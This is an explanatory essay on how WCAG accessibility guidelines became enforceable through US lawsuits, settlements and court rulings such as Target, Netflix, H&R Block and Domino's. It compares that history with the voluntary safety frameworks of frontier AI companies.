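# How voluntary technology commitments become binding: accessibility law and frontier AI safety

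## What the two fields are and what makes a commitment binding

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites and apps that people with disabilities can use. Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both fields, private bodies wrote the first detailed rules, which no law required anyone to follow. The accessibility guidelines date from 1999. Over roughly the next twenty-five years, lawsuits, settlements, purchasing rules, regulations and court orders made large parts of them enforceable in the United States, the European Union and India, though unevenly and with reversals. The AI companies' safety pledges date from 2023, and the first laws built on them are very recent.

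Some of the causes that made accessibility guidelines enforceable may also be present in AI, and others may be missing. Which ones are present affects how long the AI pledges are likely to last and who, if anyone, will be able to hold a company to them.

### Buying something with a screen reader

A blind person typically uses a computer or phone through a screen reader, a program that converts what is on the screen into synthesised speech or braille. The program works from the page's code, not its appearance. The user moves through the page one element at a time with the keyboard and hears what each element is, such as a heading, a link or a button named "Add to basket".

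The names have to be in the code for this to work. *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Public Accommodations in Web Services* (Anderson and Zhu, 2024), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of an arrow button, which needs a text description in the code to identify its function. Similarly, if a shop's checkout button is a small picture of a basket with no text attached, a sighted customer recognises the picture but a blind customer hears only "button". If the payment page then has unlabelled boxes for the card number, the expiry date and the security code, all three sound alike. The customer may have chosen a product and still be unable to pay for it. The developer can fix this by adding a few words to the code, without changing how the page looks.

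### The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines

The rules against defects of this kind are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international body that develops technical standards for the web, publishes them, and one of its working groups drafts them. W3C cannot compel anyone to follow them. Companies, disability organisations, research centres and governments worked on version 1.0. When W3C (1999) announced it, W3C said that it "encourages" website owners to use the guidelines. Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, said that "technologically it is not a very high bar".

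W3C's *Checklist of Checkpoints for Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* uses the word "must" to define its highest priority level, as a statute would. Yet in the same document, W3C defined its role as "to draw attention to the specification and to promote its widespread deployment".

Version 2.0 followed in December 2008, version 2.1 in June 2018 and version 2.2 in October 2023. WCAG 2 is made up of success criteria, each a single testable requirement that W3C grades A, AA or AAA. A page meets "Level AA" if it meets all the A and AA criteria, and US courts and settlements have usually picked this level. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.1 added 17 criteria and version 2.2 added nine more. The existing criteria stayed the same, except for one on code parsing that became obsolete, so a page that conforms to 2.2 also conforms to the earlier versions. Each dated text also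 stays unchanged at its own web address. Lawmakers depend on this stability because a regulator who cites a dated version knows which text a court will consult ten years later. W3C (2026) estimated in September that its draft of WCAG 3.0 needs several more years of work, and it does not intend the new version to deprecate WCAG 2.

### A worked example: two greys

The AA criterion on text contrast shows how exact a success criterion can be. Ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, where

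contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black text on white has the highest possible ratio, 1.05 / 0.05, or 21.

Under W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, a tester finds a colour's luminance by first dividing its red, green and blue values, which on most screens run from 0 to 255, by 255. The tester then adds 0.055 to each result, divides by 1.055 and raises it to the power 2.4 (very dark values have a simpler rule). Luminance is a weighted sum of the three converted values, with a weight of 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue. In a grey, these three values are equal, and the weights add up to 1, so the luminance is the same as any one of them.

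A grey with the value 118 in each channel has a luminance of 0.1812, and its contrast ratio on a white background is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54, so text in that grey passes. The next lighter grey, with 119 in each channel, has a luminance of 0.1845 and a ratio of 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48, so it fails. Hardly anybody could tell the two apart by eye. The second ratio can't be rounded up to a pass, because W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* counts even 4.499 as a failure.

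The 4.5 to 1 threshold builds on older technical standards, which set 3 to 1 as the minimum for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at around age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, and multiplying 3 by 1.5 gives 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision leads to about 7 to 1, the figure in the stricter AAA criterion. The threshold has exceptions, including logos and large text. W3C chose to design for 20/40 vision, and a different choice would have produced a different number. But once W3C had chosen, a shop owner, a customer and a judge who test the same page should all get the same answer.

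Many criteria are harder to test. W3C's *Understanding Test Rules for WCAG 2 Success Criteria* describes an automated rule that detects whether a table cell has a header, but not whether it is the right header. So a failed test normally proves a violation, but a pass means only that the test found none, and W3C expects human testers to check the rest. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020), which Amazon employees helped to write, says that relying on human testers is particularly difficult for large sites that change constantly.

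### The Americans with Disabilities Act

The legal duty in the United States comes from a different text, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title II forbids state and local governments to exclude people with disabilities from their services, programmes or activities. Title III covers businesses and nonprofits that are open to the public and fall into one of twelve categories, including lodging, retail and education. They must make reasonable changes and offer communication aids unless they can show that doing so would fundamentally alter their service or impose an undue burden.

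A person who suffers discrimination under Title III may sue for a court order to end it. Lawyers call this a private right of action. The Attorney General may also sue, and may ask for damages and civil penalties.

Congress passed the Act before the web was in public use, and its text does not mention websites. When Anderson and Zhu surveyed the law in June 2024, state and local governments had just become subject to a federal rule based on WCAG, but no general binding rule defined an accessible business website.

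### Three questions about a commitment

WCAG in 1999 was exact and optional. Title III is compulsory and, for websites, vague. "Is it binding?" is too blunt a question to capture the difference, and a better set comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separated three properties of a rule:

- Obligation: is the actor legally bound by it?
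- Precision: does it define unambiguously the conduct that it requires or forbids?
- Delegation: do third parties, such as courts and agencies, have authority to interpret and apply it, and to settle disputes about it?

For a domestic rule, the last property, delegation, depends mainly on who may enforce the rule, including who may start a case. Abbott and colleagues count direct access to a court for private parties as a mark of high delegation.

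Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A US statute that caps pollutant emissions is high on all three. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on the ozone layer, was binding and detailed, but its parties delegated little authority to apply it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is binding but loosely worded, and courts have spent more than a century working out what its ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" covers. Title III, applied to websites, looks much like the Sherman Act. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards in general as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation, which describes WCAG 1.0 well. Its obligation is low even though its checklist uses the word "must". Abbott and colleagues note that many UN General Assembly declarations also state seemingly unconditional duties, although the Assembly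 has no formal power to legislate.

Hardening is the process by which a voluntary norm becomes one that a court or regulator can enforce. It increases obligation and delegation, but not necessarily precision, which can even fall. A legislature that takes a list of testable criteria and enacts only the word "accessible" creates a duty but drops specifics such as the 4.5:1 contrast ratio. A settlement can bind a single retailer to every Level AA criterion, which increases all three for that retailer but leaves its competitors unaffected. A government can also reverse hardening by repealing a rule, postponing it or ceasing to enforce it.

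Abbott and colleagues observe that even a nonbinding declaration may, over time, shape what people do and what they expect of others, and so lead to firmer agreements. The route is perhaps more direct for a technical standard. A judge who has found a violation of a vague statute needs something specific to order, and a regulator needs something specific to cite. A tested document that engineers already use is the obvious candidate.

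A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour makes no difference to drivers who would normally do 50, while "drive slowly" might. The three properties also describe the rule rather than people's behaviour, so a guideline can become fully binding while most websites still fail it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition, because otherwise nobody could ask whether legal force improves it.

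### What an AI safety framework is

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The dangers covered most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could greatly speed up AI development. Frameworks also cover internal oversight and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Each company writes its own framework, and Anthropic (2026) calls its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "voluntary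 framework".

In a typical clause, the company commits to having certain safeguards in place before it goes further if tests show that a model has a certain capability. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, sets a "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches such a threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Some clauses also provide for a halt. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and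 for halting deployment in nine. All twelve had a provision for revising the document, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.

On the first of the three questions, a safety framework is about where WCAG was in 1999, because companies adopt it by choice. It is much less precise than WCAG, under which two testers who measure the same grey will agree on a contrast ratio of 4.48. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a risk is "sufficiently" small, and under a purely voluntary framework the company that wants to release the model decides. Loose wording may be justified while the science is young. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that understanding of the risks is still evolving.

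The two fields also differ in who writes the text. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) describe standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something, mostly developed by consensus, and distinguish them from high-level principles such as fairness or transparency, which give engineers little to act on. A safety framework is more concrete than a principle, but each company writes its own, about itself. A lawmaker who wanted to copy the accessibility route would have to choose among twelve documents, whereas W3C supplied a single one for accessibility. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary consensus standards are the most promising way to govern AI, and that the drawbacks of nonbinding standards are manageable. WCAG came out of roughly the kind of open process they recommend, so its record is a fair test of that argument.

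The AI documents are already changing in response to law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework alongside its existing one to explain how its practices align with California's new statute on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

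## The first lawsuits and settlements: Target, Netflix and H&R Block

WCAG first became legally binding on American companies through agreements that individual firms signed between 2000 and 2014. The disabled customers and organisations on the other side relied mainly on Title III, a 1990 law that does not mention the internet. No court had found that the companies in the four main agreements had broken that law.

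### The Justice Department's 1996 letter

The idea that the ADA applies to websites is older than WCAG. In 1996 a web designer in Iowa City, who was also a lawyer, emailed Senator Tom Harkin, the Act's sponsor, about it. The designer wrote that clients would not pay for text-only versions of their sites, which would add about 35 to 40% to the cost. Someone had recently suggested that a very strict reading of the ADA might require them, but the designer thought this was "probably stretching the law a bit". Harkin forwarded the question to the Justice Department, which enforces the Act.

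The Justice Department (1996) took the broader view. Deval Patrick, who headed its Civil Rights Division, replied that organisations covered by the ADA had to communicate effectively with disabled people, whether in print, in audio or on the internet. But he let a business offer the same information in Braille, in large print or on tape instead of fixing its web pages, as long as a note on the page, in text that a screen reader could handle, explained how to get it. He named no technical standard, but listed a few websites with design advice.

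This was an agency's opinion in a letter, and courts were free to disagree. Fourteen years later, the Congressional Research Service's *The Americans with Disabilities Act* (2010) still described the question as unresolved. Lower courts had reached different conclusions, and the Supreme Court had not addressed it.

### Bank of America: an agreement without a lawsuit

Structured negotiation resolves a legal claim through talks, without a lawsuit. The two sides choose experts jointly instead of paying rival ones. The lawyers Lainey Feingold and Linda Dardarian used it from 1995 on behalf of blind customers who could not operate Bank of America's cash machines. Feingold recalls in *The First U.S. Web Accessibility Agreement was Signed Twenty Years Ago* (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2020) that neither lawyer had heard of online banking when the talks began. Their clients, some of whom had rigged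 up modems and braille displays to reach the bank electronically, told them about it in 1998.

Bank of America signed an agreement with the California Council of the Blind and five individual customers on 14 March 2000. The *Bank of America California and Florida Agreement* (2000), published by Feingold's office, mostly concerns talking cash machines. In a short clause on the web, the bank promised its "best efforts" to make each page of its new site comply with Priorities One and Two of WCAG, "or so that it is otherwise accessible" to people with vision impairments. These were the upper two of the three levels in WCAG 1.0, which was then ten months old. The clause gave only W3C's web address, with no version number, and the words "best efforts" and "otherwise accessible" gave the bank considerable discretion.

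The agreement's enforcement terms were stricter than its promise. A consultant approved by both sides reported on progress twice a year. A party that suspected a breach had to send written notice and then meet the other side within 30 days. If the dispute was still unresolved 30 days after that meeting, either party could take it to binding arbitration before an arbitrator named in the agreement. These duties lasted until six months after the bank finished installing the cash machines. In a message to a W3C mailing list that May, Pierce (2000) called the agreement the first binding and enforceable one by a corporation to make its web services accessible.

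Feingold admits that both sides paid more attention to the cash machines. Still, the bank kept following WCAG as new versions came out, and by March 2013, according to Feingold (2013), its standard for both web and mobile was WCAG 2.0 Level AA.

### Southwest Airlines: the loss

Companies that settled in these years were paying to remove a risk that nobody could estimate. In May 2002 a federal court in Florida approved a settlement in which the retailer Claire's Stores agreed to make its site accessible. The court noted that no court had yet held that retail websites must be accessible, according to WilmerHale's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Company Websites* (2002).

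Five months later Access Now, the nonprofit behind that case, lost a similar one. It and Robert Gumson, who is blind, had sued Southwest Airlines over unlabelled graphics, poorly labelled tables, inaccessible forms and the lack of a link for skipping the navigation menu. Seitz (2002) dismissed the case, *Access Now, Inc. v. Southwest Airlines, Co*, holding that a public accommodation under the Act "must be a physical, concrete structure" (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2004), which a website is not.

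In its 2002 ruling, the court also gave WCAG little weight. Smith (2002), who circulated the ruling on an accessibility mailing list, highlighted a passage in which the judge doubted that the guidelines were an accepted standard and remarked that they were more than three years old. The judge was right that WCAG had no official standing in this dispute, but three years is not long for a technical standard.

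Access Now appealed, and in September 2004 the Eleventh Circuit declined to decide the main question. Every count in the original complaint had treated the website itself as the place of public accommodation. The judges called the issue one of "substantial public importance" and described two ways in which Title III might reach a website. JURIST's *Access Now v. Southwest Airlines* (2004) excerpts that passage. The site might itself be a place of public accommodation, or it might have a sufficient "nexus", meaning a link, to a physical place that is one. The second possibility gave the next plaintiffs a reason to sue a company with many shops.

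### Target: the nexus test

The National Federation of the Blind (NFB), its California branch and a blind student, Bruce Sexton Jr., sued the retailer Target in February 2006. According to Digital Commerce 360's *Target.com supports site design for blind people* (2008), they alleged that images on Target.com lacked text descriptions and that its image maps, pictures in which different areas act as different links, were unusable. They also alleged that blind customers could not buy anything without help because completing an order required a mouse.

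In September 2006, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel allowed part of the case to go ahead. Target had argued that Title III covers only what happens on the premises. Patel disagreed because the Act applies to the services "of" a place of public accommodation, not services "in" one, so a store's services can extend beyond its walls. But under the nexus test, the website's inaccessibility had to affect a customer's use of the stores. A blind customer who cannot use the site to order photo prints for collection at a local branch has lost a service of that store and can sue. If the same customer cannot buy an item that Target sells only online, and this doesn't affect anything the stores offer, the customer has no claim under the test.

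In October 2007 Patel certified the case as a class action, so the named plaintiffs could act for everyone in the same position. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Judgment and Order Approving Settlement and Dismissing Claims* gives the final definitions of the two classes. The nationwide definition applied the nexus test by covering legally blind people who had tried to use Target.com and "as a result" could not enjoy the goods and services in Target's stores. The California definition covered legally blind Californians who had tried to use the site, and did not mention stores.

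Title III gives private plaintiffs no damages, but California's civil rights law does, so the $6 million that Target agreed to pay in August 2008 went only to the California class. Each claimant could receive at most $7,000, according to *Target lawsuit settled* by WebAIM, an accessibility training organisation, so the fund could pay the maximum to about 857 people. WebAIM pointed out that Target had revenue of $63 billion in 2007, but also that $6 million was far more than an accessible site would have cost in the first place.

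Target also had to bring its site into line with the Target Online Assistive Technology Guidelines by 28 February 2009, a deadline reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Target settles over Web access for blind*. The NFB would certify the site and then monitor it for three years, with quarterly automated tests. Target would pay the NFB $90,000 for certification and the first year of monitoring and $40,000 for each of the next two years, a total of $170,000, plus up to $15,000 for each training session for its developers. The court left the plaintiffs' legal fees to a separate order.

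A named magistrate judge had authority to interpret and enforce the agreement throughout its term. Target did not admit wrongdoing. In exchange for Target's commitments, class members gave up their past claims, and for the length of the agreement they could not seek a court order against Target for conduct that complied with it.

These terms do not mention WCAG by name. Jim Thatcher, an accessibility specialist who was one of the site's monitors according to *NFB and Target Settle* (Thatcher, 2008), commented under WebAIM's article that Target's guidelines were consistent with Priority One of WCAG 1.0 and with the federal government's purchasing standards. So the settlement applied some of WCAG's requirements to Target.com under another name, at a lower level than Bank of America had accepted eight years earlier.

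### Netflix: a business with no store

A nexus test does not help plaintiffs suing a company that has no premises for customers to visit. In June 2011 the National Association of the Deaf, a Massachusetts deaf organisation and a deaf resident of the state, Lee Nettles, sued Netflix because only a small part of its streaming library had captions. They sued in Massachusetts, where the federal appeals court, the First Circuit, had ruled in *Carparts*, a 1994 case about a health plan, that public accommodations are not limited to physical structures.

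The First Circuit had thought it absurd to protect people who buy a service in an office but not those who buy it by telephone or post. In *Netflix Motion for Judgement Denied* (2012), Judge Michael Ponsor applied that reasoning to the web. Netflix argued that people watch its films at home, which is not a public place. Ponsor responded with Patel's distinction between services "of" a public accommodation and services "in" one, and added that Netflix's reading would also exempt plumbers and pizza delivery services from the ADA. He did not think websites had to be among the Act's examples, because Congress had listed general categories and Netflix plausibly fitted several, such as "rental establishment".

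Netflix also argued that a law Congress passed in 2010 on captions for online video displaced the general law. An agency enforces the 2010 law, and private people cannot sue under it. Ponsor held that both laws applied because a company could obey both, so the plaintiffs could still sue under the general law.

The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The court did not decide whether Netflix had the copyright permissions to add captions, or whether adding them would be an undue burden. The ruling also did not bind courts elsewhere. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, counted four federal appeals courts that had limited the Act to physical spaces, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

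Netflix settled less than four months later in a consent decree, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Netflix Consent Decree* (2012) required captions on 90% of the hours that Americans streamed by September 2013 and on every title by September 2014. Netflix said captions already covered 82% of hours when the decree began. The deadlines for captioning new titles then tightened, and by September 2016 Netflix had to add captions within seven days of release.

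The decree lasted four years. Netflix paid $755,000 for the plaintiffs' legal fees and costs and $40,000 to the National Association of the Deaf for monitoring. If a dispute arose, the two sides had to confer before returning to court. Only the parties could return to court, so a deaf subscriber who found a film without captions could only call customer service. The lawyers based the caption quality requirements on the captioning industry's standards and any federal captioning rules that applied. They did not use WCAG, although it contains criteria on captions.

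### H&R Block: WCAG 2.0 AA by name

The tax preparation company H&R Block had both a website and a chain of offices. The NFB and two blind people, Mika Pyyhkala and Lindsay Yazzolino, sued it in April 2013, again in Massachusetts. The Justice Department moved to join the case on their side and filed its own complaint in December. A consent decree that took effect on 25 March 2014 ended the case. The decree, which the accessibility site Corada reproduces in *National Federation of the Blind and USA v. HRB Digital LLC*, covered both legal theories. It described the website as a "service establishment" in its own right and noted that the site led customers to the physical offices.

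H&R Block's commitment was much stricter than Bank of America's. Its website and online tax product had to "conform to, at minimum" WCAG 2.0 Level AA by 1 January 2015, and its mobile apps a year later. The decree did not include the qualifiers "best efforts" or "otherwise accessible". It defined WCAG 2.0 as the text W3C published on 11 December 2008, as Corada shows, so the obligation did not change when W3C released version 2.1 in June 2018, nine months before the decree expired.

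Much of the rest dealt with how the company worked. H&R Block had to:

- appoint an accessibility coordinator who reported to the chief information officer;
- consider accessibility in the performance reviews of its web staff;
- fix accessibility bugs with the same priority as other equivalent faults;
- run automated tests every three months, and test at least yearly with disabled users;
- hire an outside consultant, whom all parties approved, and adopt all of the consultant's recommendations.

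For mobile apps, the company had to select an automated testing tool only "if one then exists". The lawyers had evidently noticed that tools for checking compliance lagged behind the standard.

The decree ran for five years and covered H&R Block's subsidiaries, employees and contractors. Any buyer planning to keep running the site would have had to accept the remaining obligations in writing. H&R Block paid $22,500 to each of the two individuals and a civil penalty of $55,000. If the NFB, the two individuals or the government suspected a breach, they had to give notice, wait up to 30 days for a reply and negotiate in good faith before asking the court to enforce the decree. Because a consent decree is a court order, the judge could treat defiance as contempt. WCAG 2.0 AA now scored high on obligation, precision and delegation for H&R Block alone.

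### Why other firms pay attention

A settlement binds only the parties that agree to it and anyone they bring in, such as subsidiaries. It sets no precedent for other courts because no judge has decided the disputed question, and companies negotiate with this in mind. Bank of America's agreement could not be used as evidence against the bank except in a dispute over the agreement itself, and Target's judgment had a similar clause.

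WebAIM was disappointed in the Target settlement for this reason. Accessibility specialists had hoped for a ruling that all companies must comply. Instead, WebAIM wrote, a company too small to attract an expensive lawsuit could continue as before. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, also denied that the deal set a standard. Its spokesman told Computerworld, in *Target pact won't lead to Web access standards*, that standards "can't be dictated by a single entity".

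But a company's lawyer can learn from another company's settlement roughly what a lawsuit costs and what the other side will accept. In the same Computerworld article, the class action lawyer H. Scott Leviant predicted that Target's settlement would lead many retailers to improve their sites and bring a surge of similar lawsuits. The H&R Block decree carried more weight because the federal government had signed it. InfoLawGroup told clients in *DOJ Consent Decree Provides Guidance on Web Accessibility Compliance Under ADA* (2014) that, without federal guidance, WCAG 2.0 remained "the best framework to rely upon". In November the Justice Department announced another agreement, with the grocery company Ahold and its delivery service Peapod, according to ADA Title III's *DOJ Pushes for Better Blind Access to Websites* (2014).

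The agreements also had lawyers in common. Morrison & Foerster represented the company in all four, and its partner David McDowell signed both the Netflix and the H&R Block decrees. Daniel Goldstein represented the NFB against both Target and H&R Block. Lawyers who have negotiated one agreement are likely to use it as the starting point for the next, so terms can spread even if no court requires it.

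It is harder to say how much ordinary companies changed. In 2008, WebAIM feared that the Target settlement would have little influence. It later wrote in *United States Laws* that the settlement "began a shift by similar businesses towards accessible design", but gave no figures.

### Did the settlements make WCAG the standard?

The texts of these settlements only partly support the claim, sometimes made, that they turned WCAG into the American standard. Only the first and last of the four agreements, which are fourteen years apart, name WCAG. The settlement with by far the largest payment came between them and used a retailer's private guidelines.

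Target's guidelines are the best evidence that a prominent settlement is not enough to establish a standard. They were part of a $6 million settlement that a federal judge approved, with the NFB as certifier. Yet when the NFB and Goldstein settled with H&R Block in 2014, they used WCAG 2.0, which W3C had published four months after the Target deal, instead of the text they had accepted from Target. WCAG had advantages that did not come from any settlement. It belonged to no single company, it covered deaf users and people who cannot use a mouse as well as blind users, and anyone could read it for free. When the Justice Department announced the H&R Block decree, it already called WCAG the "recognized international industry standards" for web accessibility.

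Plaintiffs have since followed W3C's updates rather than the wording of these four agreements. WebAIM reports that recent lawsuits measure websites against WCAG 2.1, which none of the agreements mentioned. Anderson and Zhu attribute the reliance on WCAG to the lack of a binding federal rule, which left developers, litigants and courts to find their own standard. The Justice Department began work on such a rule in 2010 but later abandoned it.

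The settlements probably influenced how WCAG applied more than whether anyone chose it. Both agreements that name WCAG used its middle level, since Priorities One and Two in version 1.0 made up what W3C called "Double-A" conformance. Between 2000 and 2014, the promise changed from an effort to comply to a duty to conform by a set date, with outside checks and a judge as the last step.

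## Domino's and the wave of lawsuits without a technical rule

The companies in the early cases settled, so the courts did not rule on whether a business can break the ADA online when no regulation defines an accessible website. Domino's Pizza instead fought a blind customer's claim for almost six years, and the case produced a binding answer for the western United States. Over the same period, other plaintiffs filed thousands of similar suits a year, while there was still no technical rule for business websites.

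### The complaint against Domino's

Guillermo Robles uses screen readers on his laptop and iPhone. In July 2015 he tried to order a customised pizza on Domino's website, but his screen reader could not read several parts of the site, according to the final ruling in the case, the Central District of California's *Guillermo Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC* (2021). He tried again in 2016, both on the site and in the app, and failed each time.

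He sued in September 2016 under Title III and California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law against discrimination by businesses. He alleged that "simple compliance" with WCAG 2.0 would give blind customers equal access, and asked for an order requiring that compliance, $4,000 per violation and his legal fees. Domino's called it a "nuisance lawsuit". By 20 February 2017, two days before it asked the judge to end the case, the company had added a notice giving screen reader users a phone number to call for help.

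### Fair notice: the 2017 dismissal

In *Robles v. Dominos Pizza LLC* (Central District of California, 2017), Judge S. James Otero agreed with Robles that Title III covered Domino's website, since the company runs a chain of pizza shops. But he dismissed the case because of fair notice, the constitutional principle that people must be able to know what the law requires before a court enforces it against them.

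Otero relied on an earlier case about cinemas. The Justice Department had wanted the AMC chain to rebuild theatres to give wheelchair users better sightlines, under a regulation that judges around the country read in different ways. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that AMC should not have to guess at a meaning the government had never spelled out. Otero thought the same reasoning applied to websites. The Justice Department had asked the public in 2010 whether it should adopt WCAG 2.0 Level AA, and almost seven years later it had still not decided. Robles wanted Domino's to follow guidelines that a private body had written and could change, and he had not specified a conformance level.

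Robles pointed to the government's agreements with H&R Block and Peapod. Otero gave them little weight because the Department had made them in the course of litigation. He also thought they proved the opposite of what Robles claimed, since one seemed to require Level AA and the other "Level AA or Level A". He misread the H&R Block decree, which required the "Level A and AA" criteria, so both companies had accepted Level AA. But Otero was right that no court had imposed Level AA on anyone who had not agreed to it. He searched and could not find a case in which a judge had held that a Title III business must meet a particular WCAG level.

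The judge dismissed the claims under the primary jurisdiction doctrine, which lets a court leave an issue to the agency with the relevant expertise. He also called on Congress and the Justice Department to set minimum standards. Nine months later, the Department withdrew its plans for a rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

### The duty and the remedy: the 2019 reversal

Robles appealed. Disability organisations filed briefs supporting him, while trade associations for retailers, restaurants, banks, hotels and home builders supported Domino's. A three-judge panel reversed the dismissal in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), in an opinion by Judge John Owens.

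Coverage was the easier issue. Customers use the site and app to order from physical restaurants, which satisfied the nexus test, and Domino's did not dispute the connection. Owens called the connection "critical" and did not decide whether the law would also apply if an inaccessible site did not keep anyone from a physical location.

Owens reasoned that the Constitution entitles a company to fair notice of its legal duties, but not to "a blueprint for compliance". Domino's had known of its duty since the Justice Department's 1996 letter, and it did not claim that its site was older than the letter. The statute's phrases, such as "full and equal enjoyment", were "flexible, but not ambiguous", and courts had applied them many times. AMC's case was different because the regulation there was ambiguous, and the order would have made the chain rebuild theatres that predated the government's interpretation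 of the regulation.

Domino's had also objected that Robles wanted to punish it for ignoring private guidelines. Owens answered that Robles was suing over a breach of the ADA, and that if the trial court found one, it could order compliance with WCAG 2.0 as a remedy. A site can therefore fail some WCAG criteria without violating the ADA, as long as blind customers can use it fully and equally. If they can't, a judge may require the owner to meet all of WCAG. Waiting for the Justice Department was also pointless, because it had just abandoned its rule.

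Owens's answer is sound as constitutional law, but it gives a company's web team little help. He quoted another judge's view that the ADA's flexibility is "a feature, not a bug", because a business can choose its own way of serving disabled customers. But a business that departs from WCAG finds out whether its choice was good enough only after someone sues. In the terms used for treaties, the ruling confirmed high obligation and delegation but left precision low.

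Domino's asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with support from the Chamber of Commerce and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The court declined on 7 October 2019, according to the timeline in Microassist's *The SCOTUS Decision On Robles v. Domino's Case*. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so Owens's decision remained binding only in the Ninth Circuit.

### How the case ended

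In June 2021 a different trial judge, Jesus Bernal, ruled that the website violated the ADA. He took the Ninth Circuit's distinction literally and excluded testimony by Robles's expert about whether the site met WCAG as irrelevant to liability. He relied instead on evidence about whether blind people could use the site. Nobody on either side had found it fully accessible, and Domino's own expert, who is blind, had managed to order a pizza from it in September 2020 but could not place an order for a later time.

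Domino's argued that its phone line was an adequate substitute. Robles had called it twice and hung up each time after more than 45 minutes. Bernal wrote that nobody who had "ever been hungry for a pizza" would accept this alternative. The company also argued that independent franchisees owned its California restaurants. However, only the parent company could change the website. It did so some 7,600 times during the lawsuit, so Bernal refused to make Robles list every new barrier in an amended complaint.

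Bernal ordered Domino's to make its site comply with WCAG 2.0 and to pay $4,000. Robles had wanted that sum for each failed visit, but Bernal counted a single continuing violation. Bernal left the app for trial because Domino's expert could use it. The order did not name a conformance level, the same omission that had troubled Otero four years earlier. It also used version 2.0, although 2.1 had been out for three years. The Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Another Big Win in the Domino's Pizza Accessibility Saga* (2021) explains that 2.1 did not exist when Robles sued.

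The two sides settled in June 2022, before any trial over the app. The terms may never become public, according to *Robles v. Domino's Settles After Six Years of Litigation* by Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses in these cases. The firm thought Domino's could probably have settled at the start for "a modest amount of money".

### Winn-Dixie: a trial that left no precedent

The supermarket chain Winn-Dixie also fought a lawsuit over its website, brought in Florida by Juan Carlos Gil, who is blind. Gil won at trial in June 2017. BCLP's *Retailer Loses ADA Website Accessibility Trial* describes the case as apparently the first about website accessibility to go to trial. Winn-Dixie sold nothing online, but customers could use the site to find stores, load digital coupons and refill prescriptions. Judge Robert Scola held that the site was "heavily integrated" with the stores and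 ordered the company to make it accessible.

Cost was part of the argument. Greenberg Traurig's *Judge Finds for Plaintiff in First Public Accommodations Website Trial* reports that Gil's expert estimated the repair at about $37,000, while Winn-Dixie had set aside $250,000. Scola thought $250,000 was probably too high, but even that was far less than the $9 million the company had spent over two years to launch and rebuild the site.

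In April 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed Judge Scola. It held that only physical places are public accommodations and that a website's nexus with a store does not bring it within the Act, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Legal Landscape of Website Accessibility ADA Claims*. For eight months the rule in those states was the opposite of California's. On 28 December the court withdrew its decision and declared the appeal moot in *Juan Carlos Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc* (2021). Scola's order had expired in 2020, while the appeal was pending, and federal courts may decide only live disputes (Holland & Knight, 2022). Neither the ruling for Gil nor the one for Winn-Dixie is binding now. Two weeks after the December decision, another blind plaintiff filed suit in southern Florida against a restaurant over its website, according to LexBlog.

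### How the federal courts divide

Courts disagree mostly about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online. Judges who say it doesn't rely on the statute's wording. Anderson and Zhu cite a New York judge who noted in 2021 that Congress wrote "office of an accountant or lawyer" when "accounting firm or law firm" would have been simpler, and that at least 49 of the Act's 50 examples are physical places. Judges on the other side give more weight to the Act's purpose and to its reference to the services "of" a public accommodation.

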